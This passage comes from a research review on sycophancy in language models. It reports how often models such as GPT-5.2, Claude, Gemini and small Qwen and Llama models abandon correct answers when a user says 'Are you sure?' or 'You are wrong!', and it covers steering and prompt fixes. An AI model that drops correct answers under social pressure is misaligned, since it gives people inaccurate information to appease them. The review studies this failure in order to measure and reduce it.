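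The size of these effects varies between models. When the adviser disagreed, o1-preview changed 36.2% of its answers if it could see them and 81.8% if they were hidden. GPT-4o changed 83.8% and 87.9%, so seeing its answer made it only slightly less likely to change it. A DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters couldn't use the advice, and changed its answer more often when the adviser agreed than when the adviser disagreed.

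In a test that asked which of two numbers was even, Gemma's own answers were all correct, and it changed 8.8% of them. When the researchers replaced those answers with wrong ones, it changed 74.5%, so it wasn't simply copying the earlier answer. Whose answer it appeared to be mattered more. When the prompt attributed the first answer to another language model, Gemma changed it about equally often whether it was visible (33.2%) or hidden (31.3%). This fits the ownership bias that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found in confidence ratings.

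Showing or hiding the earlier answer is therefore a setting that an operator can change by editing the conversation before the model's next turn. Hiding the answer makes sense for a second opinion without new evidence, since Gemma's confidence then matched the benchmark. After an objection, leaving the answer visible brought confidence closer to the benchmark in all three models with available token probabilities. In Gemma, this happened because the two biases partly cancelled out. It doesn't show that Gemma kept its right answers and gave up its wrong ones, because the adviser disagreed whether or not the answer was right, and the researchers didn't separate abandoned right answers from abandoned wrong ones.

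### Right answers abandoned and wrong answers repaired

Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gives a simple rule for when a challenge helps. If a is the model's accuracy before the challenge, k the share of right answers it abandons and c the share of wrong answers it repairs, accuracy changes by

(1 − a) · c − a · k

This is positive when a is below c / (c + k). A challenge is more likely to lower the accuracy of a model that is usually right, because fewer of its answers need correcting.

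Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, counted both kinds of change on 200 mathematics and reasoning questions. They replied to each answer with "Are you sure?" in one conversation and "You are wrong!" in another. The table shows their counts as percentages of the answers that were initially right or initially wrong.

| Model | Accuracy at first | Abandoned, "Are you sure?" | Repaired, "Are you sure?" | Abandoned, "You are wrong!" | Repaired, "You are wrong!" |
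|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.5% | 7% | 14% | 71% | 16% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84.5% | 1% | 23% | 8% | 35% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.5% | 54% | 9% | 23% | 16% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 36.5% | 8% | 9% | 19% | 14% |

Under Lee's rule, asking a model "Are you sure?" improves its accuracy only if that accuracy starts below a break-even point. The break-even point for GPT-5.2 was 14%, and the question lowered its accuracy from 66.5% to 33.5%. For Gemini, the break-even point was 95%, and its accuracy rose to 87%.

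Neither message contains an argument, yet GPT-5.2 gave up far more correct answers after the mild question than after the flat contradiction, and Claude did the opposite. A test with one wording is therefore weak evidence of how a model will respond to another.

The benchmark's main score treats correcting a wrong answer the same as abandoning a right one. It gives two points if the model is right both before and after the challenge and one point if it is right only once, which makes the score the average of accuracy before and after the challenge.

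Its confidence score has a similar problem. The score adds the stated confidence for right answers and subtracts it for wrong ones. Saadat and Nemzer treat Gemini's score of 13,795 as evidence of good calibration, but a model that gave the same answers and always stated a confidence of 100 would have scored 13,800.

*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) reports that two small models often abandoned right answers to trivia questions when challenged. Qwen2.5 1.5B replaced 42% of its right answers with wrong ones and corrected only 13% of its wrong answers. For Llama 3.2 1B, the figures were 43% and 14%. Of the four challenges tested, "Are you sure?" was the most damaging for Qwen, while an emotional appeal was the most damaging for Llama.

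The grading method affects these results too. If the second replies had been graded by searching for the right answer, the measured rate of giving in would have been 18 to 24 percentage points too low. A model that gives in can still mention the right answer, as in "it's not Mars, it's Venus" when the right answer is Mars.

### Drift without an objection

A model's confidence might also change in a conversation where nobody disagrees. In *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, Harshavardhan (2026) followed each question with four neutral requests, such as asking the model to elaborate. Harshavardhan predicted that stated confidence would rise and that all three models tested would show drift.

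Both predictions were wrong. From the first turn to the fifth, mean stated confidence fell by 3.2 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, rose by 0.7 for GPT-5.2 and rose by 0.1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Only Claude's change was statistically significant (p = 0.029), which is weak evidence when a study tests three models on 15 questions each. Nearly all of Claude's drop came from open-ended questions. On factual questions, the models' stated confidence stayed near 100% throughout.

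The paper also concludes that continuing a conversation disrupts calibration, but its control casts doubt on this. For the control, Harshavardhan put the same questions to Gemini in five separate conversations, and ECE was 0.327 in the first and 0.005 in the second. A model can't learn between separate conversations, so the drop must come from chance or from the scoring. Accuracy is also hard to define here, because a third of the questions were open-ended and had no single correct answer.

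### Temperature and system prompts

Lowering the temperature doesn't stop a model from switching away from right answers when challenged. Lee's models and the two small models above always picked the most likely token, and they still switched. *Ask Again, Then Fail* (2023) likewise found that a temperature of 0 didn't reliably make ChatGPT keep its answers, and sometimes made it less consistent.

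*Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) found that temperature mostly had little effect on how often GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo changed their answers when asked to rethink. The exception was GPT-4o on a test of formal fallacies, where the share of changed answers rose from 17% at T = 0 to 34% at T = 1.5. These figures include both correct answers abandoned and wrong answers repaired, and no published test appears to separate the two at different temperatures. Answers from independent runs varied more as temperature rose, so temperature probably matters more when the operator hides the earlier answer from the model.

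System prompts have had mixed results. Lee told Qwen3 (4 billion parameters) not to change its answer without a reason, but this had no measurable effect on either kind of change. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) tried a prompt telling models to stay truthful and not blindly agree with the user. On questions about common misconceptions, the prompt didn't make Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters) any less likely to abandon right answers, but it did make Llama 3.2 (3 billion) less likely to. It also raised the accuracy of both models' first answers.

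The table compares these prompts with the steering experiments described next. Genadi and colleagues don't report repair rates, but readers can calculate them from the accuracy before and after the challenge.

| Setting | Model | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt not to change without a reason | Qwen3 (4 billion) | 7.9% → 7.3% | 13.4% → 14.2% |
| Prompt to stay truthful | Gemma 3 (4 billion) | 40.7% → 40.7% | 24% → 29% |
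| Prompt to stay truthful | Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 51.7% → 37.5% | 25% → 28% |
| Steering one layer | Qwen3 (4 billion) | 6.1% → 0.0% | 13.8% → 1.5% |
| Steering attention heads | Gemma 3 (4 billion) | 40.7% → 34.4% | 24% → 39% |
| Steering attention heads | Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 51.7% → 25.0% | 25% → 22% |

### Steering against sycophancy

Lee built a vector from the difference between cases where Qwen3 kept a right answer and cases where it abandoned one. Adding the vector at one layer stopped the model from abandoning right answers, but also nearly stopped it from correcting wrong ones, and accuracy didn't change. The result would have looked perfect if only sycophancy had been measured. In a larger Qwen3 model the vector had little effect, and in OLMo 2 it did no better than a random one.

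Steering only the answers that are already right would avoid this tradeoff. Lee calculates that, with perfect identification of those answers, this would raise the smaller Qwen3 model's accuracy by 6.9 percentage points. Using classifiers to predict which answers were right, with an AUROC of up to 0.81, raised accuracy by at most 0.4 points.

Genadi and colleagues got better results by steering attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. They chose heads whose activations predicted that the model would give in, and these heads attended strongly to the user's disagreement. Steering them halved the rate at which Llama abandoned right answers and prevented few corrections of wrong ones, but steering with random vectors produced about a third of that reduction. Gemma's percentages are consistent with a test set of 164 questions, which would make its drop from 40.7%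 to 34.4% only about four answers. On exam questions from MMLU, the truthfulness prompt helped Llama about as much as steering did.

Aamir and Bin Adil looked for a steering vector in their two small models but decided none was good enough to try. In an early Qwen sample, one direction seemed to predict when the model would give in, with an AUROC of 0.81, but its AUROC fell to 0.53 on questions they hadn't used to build it. Researchers who test a vector only on the data that produced it could easily mistake a high score for a real signal.

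Most other work on sycophancy vectors measures agreement with a user's opinions, which differs from revising an answer. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) raised and lowered sycophancy fairly smoothly in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Buchan's *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) checked for side effects in a Llama 3 model by having the user take each side of a topic in turn. Steering cut agreement by 89% on topics where the model had endorsed both sides, but also cut agreement with true statements, such as that the Earth is round, by 14%.

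Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, found no such damage when they steered a Qwen3 model with vectors for the roles of sceptic and judge. The steered model agreed less with users' philosophical opinions and still gave the right answer on all 16 factual claims tested. The test was small, and none of these three experiments shows what happens to wrong answers that the model would have corrected when challenged.

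### Room to reconsider

In Lee's experiments, models answered a multiple-choice question, received the message "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and wrote a reply of limited length before giving a final answer. The length of the reply affected repairs more than any prompt or vector did.

| Model | Longest reply allowed (tokens) | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers repaired | Change in accuracy (points) |
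|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (4 billion) | 96 | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3 (4 billion) | 1,024 | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3 (8 billion) | 96 | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3 (8 billion) | 1,024 | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 |

Allowing longer replies helped mainly by letting the model correct wrong answers. It also seems to weaken the link between correcting wrong answers and abandoning right ones. With short replies, a probe trained only to predict which wrong answers the model would correct also helped predict which right answers it would abandon. The probe no longer improved on token confidence for that second prediction when the model could reply in full. Steering might therefore be more selective when a model can finish its reasoning, but Lee tested the Qwen3 vectors only on answers given without reasoning.

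Even with full replies, high token confidence was a weak sign that a model would keep a right answer. The smaller Qwen3 model abandoned 11.3% of the right answers to which it had given a probability of at least 90%, not much less than its rate of 13.6% for all right answers.

Lee's models may have corrected their answers more because they reasoned than because the user disagreed. They gave their first answers without any reasoning, so the reply to the user was their first chance to work through the question. An operator might get the same improvement by letting the model reason before it answers, without the risk that a challenge makes it abandon a right answer. Lee didn't test this. Comparing disagreement with a neutral request to work through the question would show how much the disagreement contributes.
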